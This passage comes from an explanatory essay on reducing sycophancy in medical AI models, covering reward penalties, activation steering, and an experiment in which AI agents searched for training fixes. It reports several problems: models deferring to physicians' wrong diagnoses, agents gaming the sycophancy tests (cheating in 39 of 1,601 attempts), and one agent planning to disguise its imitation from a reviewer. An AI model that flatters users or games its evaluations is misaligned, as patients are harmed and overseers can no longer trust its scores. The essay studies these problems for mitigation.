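Developers can instead leave the examples alone and correct the score. In the two-answer example, they would subtract a penalty λ from the score of the agreeing answer whenever the user is wrong:

corrected score of a = r(a) − λ

With λ = 0.41, the two answers score the same, and the model still agrees with the wrong diagnosis 20 per cent of the time, however strongly it is trained to maximise the score. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a penalty, just large enough to stop agreement from rising, changes the rest of the training as little as possible, but it does not make the model less sycophantic than it was at the start. They did not test the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

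To apply the penalty, the training system has to detect agreement and determine whether the user is wrong, and both are hard in diagnosis. If a physician mistakes thrombosis for cellulitis, a list that ranks cellulitis first and thrombosis fifth still partly agrees with the physician. A model trained to avoid the penalty could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. If developers penalised agreement whether or not the user was right, the model would learn to contradict physicians who are correct.

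An experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows more clearly how much a better reward could achieve. They told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used a reward model to select one. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time with Claude 2's reward model. With a hypothetical judge that always preferred truthful answers, the figure was about 25 per cent, because the model sometimes produced no truthful answer to select.

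Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest intervening earlier, in the comparisons themselves. They would recruit more representative raters, then check the data for groups of questions in which raters rewarded wrongful agreement and give those less weight.

### Adjusting the model's activations

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer computes long lists of numbers called *activations* and passes them to the next layer. Researchers can compare the activations for the same question with and without a user's opinion. If the difference is similar across many questions, it gives a direction that roughly corresponds to deferring to the user, and subtracting some of it while the model runs may make the model defer less. This technique, called *activation steering*, leaves the model's weights unchanged, and users can adjust its strength.

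The proposal that Chen, Wen and Kirchner reprint gives another result for Gemma 2 2B. When researchers copied the activations from the neutral prompt into the model as it processed the opinionated one, it resisted pressure 86 per cent of the time instead of 49. That suggests the model still had the information it needed and that the opinion was interfering with its use. Copying is a roundabout remedy, though, because anyone who has the neutral prompt could just ask the neutral question. Much of the improvement from copying is also hard to make permanent, since consistency training on the same model reached only about 62 per cent.

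A fixed direction doesn't require a neutral prompt, but it is less precise. The numbers that represent "the user thinks this" may also represent "the user examined the leg", so subtracting one could remove some of the other. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital has if it runs an open model on its own computers but not if it pays for a commercial chatbot.

### AI agents that search for remedies

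Choosing and tuning these methods takes researchers a long time, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do it. The test covered ten model faults, including deception and inventing facts. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

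The sycophancy experiments used Qwen3.5-2B. They tested whether it followed a user's wrong suggestion, whether its feedback on a text depended on the author, and whether it sided with people describing their own quarrels. Building on Wei's work, 98 per cent of the agents' proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Each method's score measured how much it closed the gap between the original model and a perfect one, averaged so that failure on any one test counted heavily.

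On all ten faults, the best method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. For sycophancy, that test was a set of questions that each contained a false assumption. The best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers had made proposals for. That comparison was uneven, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

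Sycophancy seems to have been one of the harder faults to fix. In runs comparing versions of the set-up, the complete version closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap on sycophancy, while the best method for deception closed 82 per cent of the gap on its tests. If a clinical model's deference rate fell by a similar proportion from 50 per cent, the share of the physician's errors that it flags would rise from 40 to about 50 per cent. Keeping the physician's opinion out of the prompt would raise that share to 80 per cent. However, the models were very small and were trained for half an hour, and a large developer can do much more.

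Training against any of the ten faults also made the models worse at following exact instructions, such as those about length or format. For five of the faults, the decline was 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The safeguard against lost abilities did not detect these declines because it could pick up only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The agents also showed that it is easy to train for the test. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. One agent noted that "embedding a wrong belief inline is exactly what the sycophancy_eval does", and planned to vary its phrasing so that a reviewer would accept the imitation. None of the reported results came from a cheating method, but methods that didn't cheat could still do well on the scored tests and poorly elsewhere. When the researchers required more original ideas, the winning method for sycophancy scored at least as well on the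 tests but worse in open-ended conversations.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The corrected model scored 65 per cent on a combined audit of all ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after full training. A shortage of data or computing does not seem to be the main obstacle to reducing a fault that developers can measure.

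### Whether the fix belongs in training

A change in training reaches people who would never take precautions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with messages from imaginary users and found that the models wrongly agreed 34.2 per cent of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent when the user seemed open to it. The physician who is certain about the cellulitis thus gets the most agreement, and only a change to the model or the software around it can help without that physician's cooperation.

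Training against sycophancy also restores warnings that the model would otherwise leave out, which physicians can't recover by discounting its agreement. It still works after the first answer, when the physician starts to argue and a private commitment no longer offers protection.

Differences between existing models suggest how much developers could reduce sycophancy without clinicians doing anything differently. After models were shown an expert's reasoning, the share of the expert's diagnoses that appeared in their answers rose by 10.6 percentage points for one version of Gemini 3 Pro and 48.5 for one version of Qwen3, according to Lopez and colleagues. For next steps, the increase ranged from 7.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 53.0 for GPT-4o. Some of that range probably comes from how good the models are at diagnosis, since a model that already lists the right diagnoses has fewer to add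 from the expert's reasoning, but that ability also depends on the developer.

Developers may resist the change for commercial reasons, since people prefer agreement. In April 2025, that preference helped an agreeable OpenAI model pass its trial with users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so public complaints can outweigh satisfaction scores when the flattery is blatant. Content steering is much less likely to cause complaints because it doesn't look like flattery.

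Developers could also mistakenly believe they had solved the problem. The agents' tests for sycophancy covered general questions, feedback on writing and personal quarrels, but not diagnosis. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that training against a single test did not improve performance on others. A model could therefore score well on general sycophancy and still repeat the clinician's own list. Developers would need several clinical tests, including ones like those of Lopez and colleagues.

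Such tests would also have to penalise stubbornness, which some of the models that resist false challenges already show. Chen, Wen and Kirchner give the example of training a model to prefer keeping its answer when the user asks "Are you sure?", which is an improvement only if the first answer was right. Kim and colleagues propose a gentler method, in which models learn to acknowledge the user's point but still disagree, as in "Yes, but…". They haven't tested it, and a model that learned the pattern too well would also disagree with correct diagnoses.

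Hospitals mostly have to use the model they are given. The drug-name experiment shows that retraining a small model costs very little, so a hospital with technical staff could do it, but it would then be responsible for finding side effects like the refused recall notices. If a hospital uses a commercial model, an update may undo the developer's fixes. The hospital's own settings also matter. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, wrongful agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, so better training can apparently make the profile almost harmless. A hospital can also leave the profile out at no expense.

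Lopez and colleagues want models trained for clinical work rather than for consumers. That would mean using raters who can tell when a physician is wrong, and rewards that favor useful objections over pleasant answers. Their argument is persuasive, since a member of the public who clicks a thumbs-up cannot judge whether a list of diagnoses should have included a blood clot. But it rests on tests of already trained models, and a trial of clinical training itself would be better evidence.

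Chen and colleagues' retraining worked well on drug names, but they still don't think training the model is enough. In Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, Shan Chen says it is very hard to align a model to every type of user, and the senior researcher, Danielle Bitterman, calls for "training both patients and clinicians to be safe users of LLMs", mainly by showing them the kinds of errors models make. Recognising errors can be hard even after training, as flawed advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan despite their 20-hour course. A course might do more good by teaching clinicians to leave their diagnosis out of the first prompt, which doesn't require them to spot errors.
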